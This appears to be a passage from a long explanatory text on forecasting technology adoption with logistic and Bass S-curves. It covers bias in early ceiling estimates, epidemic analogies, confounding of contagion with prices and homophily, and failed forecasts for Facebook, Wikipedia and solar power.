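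Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimated ceiling can drift either way as observations arrive, which is a reason for caution about that advice. Their model includes the Bass model as a special case, but it lets people differ in how inclined they are to buy, and its curves can lean further to the left or right than a Bass curve. In both simulated data and twelve real data sets, the estimated ceiling fell when the data had a longer right-hand tail than the Bass model allows, so that adoption trailed off slowly, and rose when the data leaned the other way. A forecaster in the middle of a launch sees only the left part of the curve and can't easily know which case applies.

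The general model did not solve the forecasting problem either. On real data it forecast better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's at two and three periods ahead. In some cases its estimates drifted much more than those of the Bass model, even on artificial data that Bemmaor and Lee generated from the general model itself.

### Fitting curves with a known ceiling

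Nobody knows a real product's true ceiling until late in its life, but in a simulation researchers can choose the ceiling and measure how far estimates miss it. One simulation starts from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.3 a year, adds random errors of roughly 10% to the early counts, and produces 10,000 artificial histories of 50 annual observations each. It then fits a new logistic curve to each history, with the data ending when adoption reaches 5% of the ceiling.

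The results depend heavily on the fitting method. One method converts each count into the logarithm of adopters divided by holdouts, ln(U/(L − U)), where L is the ceiling. On a logistic curve this quantity rises in a straight line, so the forecaster tries different ceilings and picks the one that makes the points straightest. This method suits the simulated errors, whose spread is constant on the converted scale. The other method, non-linear least squares, minimizes the squared gaps between the curve and the raw counts.

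| Method, with 5% of the curve observed | Median estimate of the ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line fit | 0.4 of the true ceiling | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Fit to raw counts | 0.7 of the true ceiling | 0.2 to 20 |

The straight-line method consistently underestimates the ceiling. Even the 75th percentile of its estimates is barely more than half the true value. It also puts the midpoint about seven years after the last observation, instead of the true ten. Its forecast follows the real curve up to about 20% of the true ceiling, then flattens while real adoption keeps climbing.

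The raw-count method has the more accurate median estimate, but a quarter of its estimates are more than 20 times too high. It assumes that every count has an error of the same absolute size. In these data the errors grow with the counts, so the last few observations, which have the largest errors, dominate the fit. Its average forecast is far too high, while its median forecast is too low. A forecaster with one real product gets only one of these forecasts and cannot tell how far off it is, or in which direction.

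Both methods estimate the growth rate about right. Early data therefore show how fast a technology is spreading but give little indication of how far it will spread.

Estimates of the ceiling are biased low until the data cover 30 to 40% of the curve. The bias appears with other kinds of random error too. With the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that is steepest at 37% of its ceiling, the bias ends sooner, at around 20%.

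A forecaster who plans to wait until a third of the curve is visible must already know the ceiling to tell when that point has come. In 1910 the population of the United States was 47% of Pearl and Reed's ceiling, well past a third. But it was only 21% of the 442.5 million ceiling of a logistic curve that Texas A&M University fitted to the censuses through 2000.

Uncertainty about the ceiling becomes small near the end of a curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to cumulative US crude oil production, with data covering 85% of the curve, and estimates the ceiling to within ±2.8% at 95% confidence. That ceiling applies only to oil from the traditional extraction method, not to all US oil, and the estimate assumes that production will stay on the same curve.

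### A correction and its conditions

Because the simulated bias follows a regular pattern, a forecaster can try to reverse it. The procedure relies on the growth rate and the noise, which early data estimate fairly well:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data in the usual way.
2. Generate many artificial histories with the same growth rate and noise and a known ceiling, and cut them off at different stages of adoption.
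3. Fit each artificial history in the same way, and find the stage at which the fits place the midpoint as far from the last observation as the real fit does.
4. Work out the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the true one at that stage. Divide the real estimate by this ratio, then estimate the growth rate and midpoint again.

If the first fit gives a ceiling of 4,000, and fits to artificial histories at the same stage give only 0.4 of the true ceiling on average, the corrected estimate is 4,000 divided by 0.4, or 10,000. In simulations with 5% of the curve observed, this correction raises the median estimate from 0.4 of the true ceiling to about the true ceiling. The middle half of the corrected estimates runs from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling, which is still a wide range but far better than before.

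The correction works only if the artificial histories resemble the real one. The errors have to scale with the curve, so that a product with a ceiling of a million has errors a hundred times larger than a similar product with a ceiling of ten thousand. If the errors have a fixed size instead, generating realistic histories requires knowing the true ceiling, and the method becomes circular. The estimates of growth and noise also have to be accurate, and they aren't when the series is short and the errors are large. Finally, adoption has to stay on one logistic curve throughout.

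Applications of the method to solar panels and electric cars fit these conditions poorly. The estimated noise is about four to five times higher than in the main simulations, and the electric car series has only 15 annual observations. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the growth of both technologies. The corrected forecasts are higher than the uncorrected ones, as expected, but the method's good record in simulations is weak evidence that they are right.

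### Epidemics have the same problem

Early data have the same limitation for actual diseases, which do spread by contagion. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain by adding a fourth group to the SIR model, people in confinement, who can't catch the disease while they stay home. In this model, if the lockdown is strict enough, the number of infected people peaks and falls. If it is too weak, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The curve bends in both cases, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that a peak is coming.

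Castro and colleagues fitted this model to official figures up to March 29, 2020. They used a Bayesian method, which yields a range of parameter values weighted by how well they agree with the data and with prior assumptions. The epidemic peaked in only 26% of the resulting trajectories. In the rest, the lockdown slowed it but didn't stop it. Although the model fitted the past data well, the epidemic peaked at one end of its 95% range and kept growing at the other.

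The actual peak came around April 18. That doesn't refute a 26% forecast, especially since Spain closed all nonessential businesses on March 30, the day after the data ended. But a forecaster who used only the best-fitting parameters would have given a single answer and hidden how little the data supported it. The later course was still uncertain after the peak. With data up to May 9, the model's predicted dates for cases falling below 1,000 spanned about three months.

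Better data would not have been enough. Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model, fitted the growth phase, and again got a wide range of possible futures. Three exact counts determine a logistic curve, as in the formula above, but only if the forecaster knows that the counts are exact and that the curve is logistic. The fitting method allowed for errors of unknown size, as it would have to with real data. Castro and colleagues also found that adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

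Chance adds some uncertainty that no amount of data can remove. *Time evolution of predictability of epidemics on networks* (Holme and Takaguchi, 2014) simulated outbreaks among 2,500 people, stopped them at successive moments and restarted each one 1,000 times from the same state with the same rates. The restarted outbreaks still ended at different sizes. In a very large population such differences mostly average out, so for a mass-market technology they matter mainly at the start, when a handful of users can decide whether it catches on.

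### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Every curve that Faranda and colleagues fitted to French COVID-19 data had an R² above 0.99, meaning that it accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data. The forecasts still disagreed widely. The standard confidence intervals did not reflect this disagreement, since each was about as narrow as the line on the graph.

Cumulative counts rise smoothly and never fall, so many smooth rising curves will fit them with a high R². Data favor one curve over another only where the two predict different values. In the three-count example, curves with ceilings of 2,000 and 4,000 predict third counts of 380 and 390, so data accurate only to 3% give no grounds for choosing between them. The forecast depends on the part of the curve where the candidates differ, and a good fit to the early counts doesn't test that part.

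Castro and colleagues call it a "causal fallacy" to assume that a model which reproduces the past well will predict the future equally well. Pearl and Reed recognized this in 1920, writing in the opening of their paper (reprinted by Shulman) that fitting a curve to data cannot by itself reveal the law behind the growth. They proposed a law anyway, reasoning that growth should depend on the current population and the room left for it. Its close fit to thirteen censuses then seemed to support both the law and the population ceiling it implied. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, considers overconfident curve fitting especially likely for technologies in their earliest phase, and prefers to treat S-curves as regularities in the data rather than as causes.

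A precise estimate can still be far off. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (the 2020 S-curve study) put the final number of US COVID-19 cases at 1,760,569, but the country went on to record more than 100 million.

 Its authors had themselves cautioned that predictions from the early stages of an epidemic are often futile and misleading.

Information from outside the series narrows the range of plausible final sizes. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that the projected final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Setting a plausible date for it brought the projected size closer to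 the final estimate while the outbreak was still growing. For technologies, the nearest equivalent is the record of earlier ones. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) used that record to make forecasts from only 5% adoption that were typically within a factor of two.

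## Why an S-shaped curve does not show that adoption is contagious

An epidemic model's close fit to adoption data is weak evidence about why people adopt. Contagion produces an S-curve, but so do several processes in which nobody influences anybody, and the resulting adoption counts can be almost identical. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) repeat an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When a shower starts, many people in the street open their umbrellas at about the same time, but they are reacting to the rain, not to one another.

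### How a falling price draws an S-curve

Suppose every household has a highest price it would pay for a new device. These limits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 150, and each household buys as soon as the price drops to its limit. The device costs 1,000 at launch and gets 50 cheaper every year. The share of households that have bought it by year t is then

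F(t) = Φ((t − 10)/3)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The 10 is the year in which the price reaches the mean, and the 3 is the number of years the price takes to fall by one standard deviation. The table compares this curve with a logistic curve that has its midpoint in year 10 and a growth rate of 0.57 a year.

| Year | Price | Bought, by price limits (%) | Logistic curve (%) |
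|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 750 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 600 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 400 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| 15 | 250 | 95.2 | 94.5 |

The two curves never differ by much more than one percentage point, which is less than the error in most adoption data. A forecaster who assumed contagion would interpret the 0.57 as the number of new buyers that each early owner recruits in a year, even though owners in this example recruit nobody.

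The mistake doesn't show up in the purchase rate among households that have not yet bought, either. That rate rises from about 3% a year in year 5 to about 27% in year 10 because the price is falling. The falling price also increases the number of earlier buyers, so the two rise together, as the Bass model predicts, and a regression would produce a large imitation coefficient.

The example also works if the price falls by a constant percentage each year and the logarithms of the price limits follow a bell curve, because the logarithm of the price then falls by the same amount each year. Better quality or rising incomes could also bring the price within households' limits. If the price fell by 100 a year instead of 50, adoption would reach the halfway point in five years, and someone fitting a contagion model would attribute the faster spread to a more infectious product.

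### Epidemic and threshold explanations

Geroski (1999), in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, contrasts the two main explanations of the S-curve. In the epidemic explanation, people adopt late because they lack information about what the technology does and how to use it. In the threshold explanation, firms have different goals and abilities, so they want the technology at different times even if they all know about it. Economists often call the threshold explanation a probit model, after a statistical method for yes-or-no choices that uses the same bell curve as the price example.

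Geroski also describes two less common explanations for an S-curve. Population ecologists attribute it to density, because early users make a technology respectable, which attracts more users, and later competition among users limits how many more take it up. In models of information cascades, people first choose between rival variants of a technology, and once one variant takes the lead, the rest copy that choice.

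The threshold idea is almost as old as the Bass model. According to Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, the economist Paul David showed in a 1969 paper that S-shaped adoption can come from differences among adopters. The paper remained unpublished for many years.

The threshold explanation implies that a technology should spread faster if it improves faster. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, tested this on 18 products in the United States, from automobiles to personal computers, and found that faster improvement did go with faster adoption. Improvement also didn't slow when adoption did. This matches the price example, where adoption levels off while the price is still falling steadily, because few households are left to buy. But the link between improvement and adoption doesn't rule out contagion,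 because Mansfield's contagion model also let an innovation spread faster if it was more profitable, and an improving technology usually becomes more profitable to use.

Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004), in *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, looked for signs of both contagion and income differences in published Bass estimates. They analyzed the ratio q/p, which compares imitation with independent adoption and determines how pronounced the S-shape is. If people's thresholds for adopting depend on their incomes, the ratio should be higher in countries with more unequal incomes, and it was. It was also higher for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have good reason to watch what others choose, and it varied with national culture mostly as contagion would predict. What marketers call the imitation coefficient therefore seems to mix real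 imitation with income differences, and a fitted curve can't separate them.

### Doctors and a heavily advertised drug

The classic evidence for contagion in adoption comes from James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, who tracked when 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities began prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard demonstration that innovations spread through social ties. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor.

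Van den Bulte and Lilien then added a cause that earlier analyses had left out, the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week, and its sales representatives also visited doctors. Of the doctors the original researchers interviewed, 57% said a sales representative had first influenced them to adopt, and only 7% said a colleague had. But colleagues were the most common final source of information before a doctor adopted (28%).

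The new analysis covered 121 doctors over 17 months, during which 105 of them adopted tetracycline. For each month, Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would start. They measured exposure to adopting colleagues in four ways. Two were based on whom a doctor turned to for advice or discussion, and two on colleagues in similar network positions, whom a doctor might copy for fear of losing status. They measured marketing by counting advertising pages in three medical magazines, and estimated that the effect of past advertising faded by a quarter each month.

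Without the advertising data, all four measures showed significant contagion. The odds of adopting in a given month were two to three times as high for a doctor with the maximum exposure as for a doctor with none. Once the model included advertising, none of the four effects was significant, and two were slightly negative. Lederle's advertising had a large effect, and a model with advertising but no contagion fitted the data about as well as the models with both.

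This finding has limits. The advertising measure changed from month to month but was the same for every doctor, so it could explain only when adoption sped up, not why one doctor adopted before another. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledged that their model combines hearing about a drug with judging it, so a strong effect of advertising on whether doctors heard about the drug could hide a moderate influence of colleagues on how they judged it. A later reanalysis, which let the baseline chance of adoption differ by city and month, found that doctors' networks contributed to their decisions.

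Tetracycline was also unlikely to spread by word of mouth because it resembled antibiotics that doctors already used, it had fewer side effects, and doctors could see within days whether it worked. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, still found a contagion effect after controlling for time, individual salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. The effect was modest, with contagion adding about 11% to the direct effect of marketing (the "social multiplier").

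### Friends who resemble each other

People also tend to befriend people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. If two friends both love gadgets, they may buy the same phone in the same week without either influencing the other.

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured how much this matters. They followed the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months. At first sight, adoption looked contagious. The percentage of adopters among a user's contacts was five times higher for adopters than for non-adopters. Friends were also two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were random.

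The researchers then compared each user who had an adopter friend with a user who had none but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics such as age, location, phone and the web pages they viewed. In the first two-week period, people with an adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matched counterparts. Overall, the usual methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700%. Similarity explained just over half of the adoptions among people with an adopter friend, leaving at most 49.8% for influence.

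The overestimate was largest early in the product's life, because the first adopters resembled each other most. Forecasters typically have only early data, so they are likely to overestimate contagion the most. In the comparison with random users, each additional adopter friend seemed to add more influence than the one before, but after matching, each added the same amount or less.

Aral and colleagues describe their estimate of influence as an upper bound, since friends could be alike in ways that the 46 characteristics missed. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) found support for this in a different network in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*. They used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their past adoptions, and matching people on those preferences reduced the estimated influence more than matching on observable characteristics did.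 However, Yahoo! Go was no more useful to people whose friends had it, so influence could well be stronger for messaging apps or social networks.

### Why more network data may not help

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, argue that observing more people for longer usually can't solve this problem. They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off bridges. Suppose they became friends because both seek thrills, a trait that no researcher has recorded. Joey's jump last week is evidence that he seeks thrills. Since friends tend to share the trait, it is also evidence that Ian does, and thrill-seekers are more likely to jump. Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's future behavior, whether or not Joey influences him.

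If the trait that friends share is unmeasured, records of who knows whom and who did what when are compatible with both contagion and the shared trait. Separating the two requires either strong assumptions about the form of the relationships between the variables or enough measurements to capture the traits that drive friendship or behavior. Matching people on 46 characteristics relies on having enough measurements.

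Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular method for telling influence from similarity. The method assumes that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, real influence should flow mainly from Joey to Ian, while similarity should have the same effect in both directions. Researchers had used such an asymmetry to argue that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which a hidden trait shaped both friendships and behavior, and nobody influenced anybody. Over 5,000 runs, the average apparent influence of the named friend on the person naming them was 0.026, against 0.002 in the other direction. The named friend's apparent influence was the larger of the two, as real influence would predict, in about 77% of runs.

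Contagion can also be mistaken for a difference in preference between groups. In another simulation, people in two social groups copied their neighbors' choices, and group membership had no effect of its own on anyone's choice. Because most people's neighbors belonged to their own group, one choice still became associated with one group, and in the run shown, the association later reversed. A forecaster who looked at a single moment could conclude that the product suited only one group and set the ceiling on adoption far too low.

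Events that affect one friend but not the other can help separate influence from other reasons friends behave alike. In *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, Aral and Nicolaides (2017) used weather in this way, with five years of records from about 1.1 million runners. Rain in one city keeps a runner there indoors but has no direct effect on a friend in a dry city, so if the friend also runs less, influence is the likely reason. They found that exercise is contagious, but that less active runners influenced more active ones and not the reverse, and that women were influenced only by other women. A contagion model with a single imitation coefficient averages over such differences, so its forecast can go wrong when the mix of users changes.

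### Contagion that does not spread like a disease

Even where adoption is contagious, the standard equations may describe it wrongly. They assume random mixing, in which every non-user is equally likely to meet every user, and a fixed chance that each meeting passes the technology on. Under these assumptions, one contact can be enough for someone to adopt, as it can be for catching flu.

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy studied behaviors that people take up only after several others have, for example because the behavior is risky or is useful only when others do it too. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* distinguishes this complex contagion from simple contagion, which can spread through a single contact, and describes traditional epidemic models as unsuitable for complex contagion.

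A small calculation shows how much the distinction matters at the start. Suppose everyone has ten acquaintances drawn at random from the population.

| Adopters in the population | People with at least one adopter acquaintance | People with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |

At 1% adoption, a technology that people take up after one contact has adopted it can reach about 22 times as many people as one that requires two such contacts. At 30% adoption, the gap has almost closed. Under random mixing, a technology that requires two contacts would therefore grow very slowly at first and might die out, but it would grow quickly if it got past that stage. A forecaster who extended its early growth rate would then underestimate adoption.

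If the adoption rate among holdouts is proportional to the square of the share who have adopted, growth is fastest when adoption reaches two thirds of its ceiling, rather than half, as on a logistic curve. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve and doubled the number of adopters at that point would also get the ceiling wrong, overestimating it by a third.

Real social networks are clustered, meaning that a person's friends often know one another, and this changes the forecast again. Two adopters in a cluster often share several friends, so a behavior can spread locally even when only 1% of the population has adopted it. In Centola's experiment, behavior spread faster and further in clustered networks than in random ones. Clustering usually makes simple contagion slower and less extensive, because users keep meeting people who have already adopted. Growth then slows while most of the population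 has yet to hear of the technology, and forecasters who fit a logistic curve can mistake this slowdown for the approach to the adoption ceiling.

It is unclear how common complex contagion is. Aral and Nicolaides found that it did not explain the influence among the runners they studied. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* describes an attempt to infer from individual histories whether a person adopted independently, after one contact or after several. In simulated data, information about the person and their direct contacts was generally enough to tell these cases apart, but accuracy depended on the strength of each mechanism. A total count of adopters does not include these individual histories.

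### How far online adoption spreads

Disease-like growth also needs long chains, in which one person infects another, who infects a third. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, looked for such chains in seven online settings, including news links on Twitter, a Facebook app and a paid calling service. They sorted all adoptions into cascades, each made up of a "seed" who adopted without a visible source and everyone whose adoption traced back to that person. They could track referrals in three settings. In the other four, they credited each adoption to the first contact who had adopted earlier, which overstates influence if the contacts adopted only because they were similar.

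| Setting | Adopters or adoptions | Average cascade size | Adoptions within one step of a seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness (a charity campaign) | 59,000 | 1.2 | 99% |
| Zync (shared video watching) | 374,000 | 1.4 | 96% |
| News stories on Twitter | 288,000 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Videos on Twitter | 1.3 million | 1.1 | 96% |
| Yahoo! Voice (paid calls) | 1.8 million | 1.2 | 94% |

The two smallest settings gave similar results. Most cascades consisted of the seed alone, and in every setting less than 10% of adoptions belonged to cascades of more than ten people.

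If cascades average 1.2 adopters, one adopter in six followed somebody else, so each adopter recruited about 0.17 others on average. Across the seven settings, this average ranges from about 0.1 to 0.3. In an SIR model, the number of users shrinks from the first day if each user recruits fewer than one other on average.

Yahoo! Voice gained 1.8 million customers. Most of that growth must have come from new seeds, who may have seen an advertisement, read the news or found the service on their own. Even the largest cascades, all on Twitter, were shallow. In two of the four largest, almost everyone had copied the link from a single user with a very large following, which resembles a broadcast more than an epidemic.

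If adoption works this way, the number of users depends on the amount of publicity. Doubling the number of seeds doubles the number of adopters, and most of the growth stops when the publicity does. A contagion model fitted during a long campaign would instead predict that existing users keep recruiting others after the campaign ends.

Goel and colleagues could not track conversations in person, though they suspected these accounted for few adoptions of online products. They also cite an internet chain letter that seems to have spread through hundreds of generations of senders, but such long chains were rare in their own data and produced only a small share of adoptions.

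### When a model with the wrong mechanism still forecasts well

A forecaster can reasonably reply that the mechanism doesn't matter if the forecast is right. In the price example, a logistic curve with the correct ceiling predicts sales almost perfectly as long as the price keeps falling by 50 a year, because the contagion term stands in for the price.

An extension of the Bass model shows why this can happen so often. As Langrené and colleagues describe it, the extension multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x(t), which depends on the percentage change in price and on other influences:

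rate of adoption among holdouts = (p + qF) × x(t)

If the price falls by the same percentage every year and nothing else changes, x is constant, and the result is an ordinary Bass curve with p and q both multiplied by x. A forecaster who ignored prices would get a good fit and a good forecast. If x is 1.5 and the fitted coefficients are the familiar p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, then without price cuts the coefficients would be 0.02 and 0.25, and new adoptions would peak after 9.3 years instead of 6.2.

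This defense fails when a price, an advertising budget or access to the product stops changing as it did while the forecaster was collecting data, because the change affects adoption but not the forecast. Suppose the price of the device in the price example stops falling in year 8, at 600. By then 25% of households have bought it, and nobody else will, because every remaining household's limit is below 600. The logistic curve still predicts 50% by year 10 and about 95% by year 15. If the growth had come from word of mouth, the price freeze might have slowed it without ending it.

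Advertising makes a similar difference in the tetracycline study. In the model with advertising alone, Lederle's campaign at its height multiplied a doctor's odds of adopting in a given month by about 3.5. The effect of past advertising faded by a quarter each month, so stopping the campaign would have cut those odds by almost half within two and a half months. The models without advertising would have predicted no drop, because doctors who had already adopted would still influence their colleagues.

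A staged release can also produce an S-curve without contagion. If a company opens a service region by region and interested people join as soon as they can, the user count follows the release schedule. It will trace an S-curve if the company starts with a few small regions, moves on to the large ones and leaves some small ones for last. A contagion model fitted midway would assume that users were recruiting one another, so it would predict further growth even if the company canceled the remaining launches.

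## How changing products, prices and markets break a fitted curve

A forecaster who fits a curve assumes that more than the release schedule will stay the same. The logistic and Bass equations have a constant ceiling and constant rates, so the forecast is right only if the technology's availability, functions, price and competition don't change.

### How the ceiling and the rates move

The ceiling on adoption depends first on who may join. Facebook raised its ceiling each time it relaxed its early requirement of a university email address. A new version of a product can also raise the ceiling if it is useful to people who had no use for the old one. A lower price raises the ceiling if it brings in people who could never have afforded the product, but it raises only the rate of adoption if it persuades eventual buyers to buy sooner. A rival product can lower both the ceiling and the rate.

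Bundling can add users without existing users recruiting them. If a company adds a feature to a program that 500 million people already have, as software companies have done with AI features, the feature can gain millions of users in a week. Governments can subsidize a technology, which works like a price cut, or restrict it, which can stop growth at any point on the curve.

To allow for such changes, a forecaster can write the ceiling as a quantity that varies with time:

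dU/dt = rU(1 − U/L(t))

Suppose the growth rate r is 0.5 a year, the ceiling is 100 million and the service has 90 million users. It gains 4.5 million users a year, and a curve fitted to its user counts shows a nearly full market. If the company then enters a region that lifts the ceiling to 150 million, growth jumps to 18 million a year. The earlier counts could not have predicted this jump, because they followed the old ceiling.

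A slowly rising ceiling also causes forecasting errors. If it grows by 2% a year in this example, the number of users settles at 96% of the ceiling and then grows by 2% a year for as long as the ceiling does. The doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) backtested forecasts for gas and hydropower, whose shares of world energy had leveled off. When the model used a fixed ceiling, actual output rose above the forecast range because total energy use was still growing. When the ceiling grew with the market, the forecasts for both were accurate, partly because their output grew at a steady rate of about 2% a year.

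### A ceiling for Facebook in 2011

In October 2011, seven months before Facebook went public, Cauwels and Sornette (2011) estimated its value in *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* by forecasting its number of users. They had 15 published counts, from 1 million in December 2004 to 750 million in July 2011. An exponential curve fitted the counts up to February 2010, but it would have exceeded the world's population before the end of 2012. Adding the two latest counts roughly tripled the error of the exponential fit, and Cauwels and Sornette concluded that growth had switched to a logistic curve.

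To find the ceiling, they plotted the growth rate between successive counts against the average number of users. On a logistic curve, the points lie on a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling. Their line started at 140% a year and reached zero at 0.81 billion users. A further fit adjusted the ceiling to 0.84 billion. For two more optimistic scenarios, they used the upper confidence limits of the ceiling at 80% and 95%. They then assumed a profit of one dollar per user per year for 50 years and discounted it at 5% a year.

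| Scenario | Ceiling (users) | Implied value of Facebook | Monthly users had passed the ceiling by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.84 billion | $15.3 billion | end of 2012 |
| High growth | 1.11 billion | $20.2 billion | end of 2013 |
| Extreme growth | 1.82 billion | $32.9 billion | end of 2017 |

Investors had valued the company at about $50 billion that January, and press rumors put its value as high as $100 billion. Cauwels and Sornette called the user forecasts their "hard numbers" and the profit and discount rates their soft ones. But Facebook had 3.07 billion monthly users at the end of 2023, 3.7 times the base-case ceiling and 1.7 times the extreme one.

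The confidence limits were too narrow because they measured only the scatter of past growth rates around one straight line, and so assumed that the line would not change. Cauwels and Sornette had listed the limited number of phones and computers among the constraints on growth. By the end of 2013, 945 million people a month used Facebook on a mobile device, more than the base case allowed for across all devices.

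Some of the error is the usual downward bias in ceilings estimated from early data, since the 750 million users Facebook had in July 2011 were only a quarter of its 2023 count. The recent counts were also ambiguous. Facebook had 250 million users in July 2009 and 500 million in July 2010, so it was growing by a steady 250 million a year. The three-count formula for a logistic ceiling gives 1 billion for these figures. Whenever three counts rise by equal amounts, the formula puts the ceiling at twice the middle one, because a logistic curve is straightest at its midpoint. It therefore gives the same result for any steady growth, whether or not the market is half full.

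Cauwels and Sornette were right that Facebook's percentage user growth would slow. It fell from 50% in the year to July 2011 to 16% in 2013. But Facebook added an average of 184 million users a year over the following decade.

### How many articles Wikipedia would hold

English Wikipedia is a cleaner test because anyone can count its articles. In 2009, Suh, Convertino and colleagues reported in *The Singularity is Not Near* that its growth had stopped accelerating. The number of monthly editors had peaked at 820,532 in March 2007, and people were adding new articles more slowly. Wikipedia's volunteers, who had earlier assumed exponential growth, now drew logistic curves with ceilings of 3, 3.5 and 4 million articles.

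A Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly than a logistic one, was fitted in June 2010 and had a ceiling of about 4.4 million articles, according to Wikipedia's page on its own size. *A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth* (Stolfi, 2009) instead assumed that the number of new articles per day would halve about every four and a half years. One version of the paper gives a limit of a little over 8 million articles, while the abstract of Stolfi's technical report from the same month gives 5.9 million with the same rates. Starting from the 465,000 articles added in 2009, those rates lead to about 6 million, so the lower figure seems to be the one consistent with them.

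| Projection | Ceiling (million articles) | Passed in |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, lowest | 3.0 | 2009 |
| Logistic, middle | 3.5 | 2010 |
| Logistic, highest | 4.0 | 2012 |
| Gompertz | 4.4 | 2013 |
| Stolfi, technical report | 5.9 | 2019 |
| Stolfi, other version | just over 8 | not yet |

*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia had around 7 million articles in December 2025. A year later, it has 7.27 million.

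The Gompertz curve fitted very well when the volunteers drew it. It gives 3.144 million articles for the start of 2010, which matches the count to the nearest thousand. For the start of 2025 it gives 4.37 million, but the actual count was 6.93 million. It predicts only about 2,100 new articles during 2024, when editors added 169,000.

Suh and colleagues had already noted that if the world's stock of knowledge were fixed, articles about it should accumulate along a logistic curve, but that new discoveries and events keep adding topics. They sketched a model whose limit grows over time. If the limit rises by a fixed number of articles a year, annual additions settle at that number instead of falling to zero. Wikipedia's additions fell from 665,000 in 2006 to 164,000 in 2022, then held at about 169,000 in both 2023 and 2024.

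The steady additions could reflect a roughly constant supply of volunteer hours, which Suh and colleagues listed as another possible limit, rather than the arrival of new topics. The community's rules may also have mattered. From the end of 2005 unregistered visitors could no longer create articles, and the share of edits that other editors reversed rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 5.8% in 2008.

The product changed too. The average article grew from 599 words in January 2010 to 690 in January 2025, so the encyclopedia's text grew faster than its article count.

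### Solar power and electric cars

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections of solar power every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, discusses Auke Hoekstra's graph of these projections. In edition after edition, the agency's main scenario kept annual installations at about their current level. Actual installations rose each year, and the agency's next projection started higher but was again flat.

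The 2015 edition forecast that yearly additions of all renewables would stay at 144 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) of capacity through 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports additions of 800 GW in 2025, more than five times as much. Solar alone accounted for 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

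The IEA's price assumptions were part of the problem. The Energy Watch Group, the campaigning organization behind the 2015 criticism, noted that solar plants already cost as little that year as the IEA assumed they would between 2025 and 2040. A later study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, summarized in pv magazine, found that the agency projected total energy demand fairly accurately but largely underestimated renewables, especially solar.

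Some revisions have been downward. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for renewable growth from 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, and solar made up more than 70% of the cut, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). China accounted for over 129 GW of the reduction because its government had changed how it auctions renewable power, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*.

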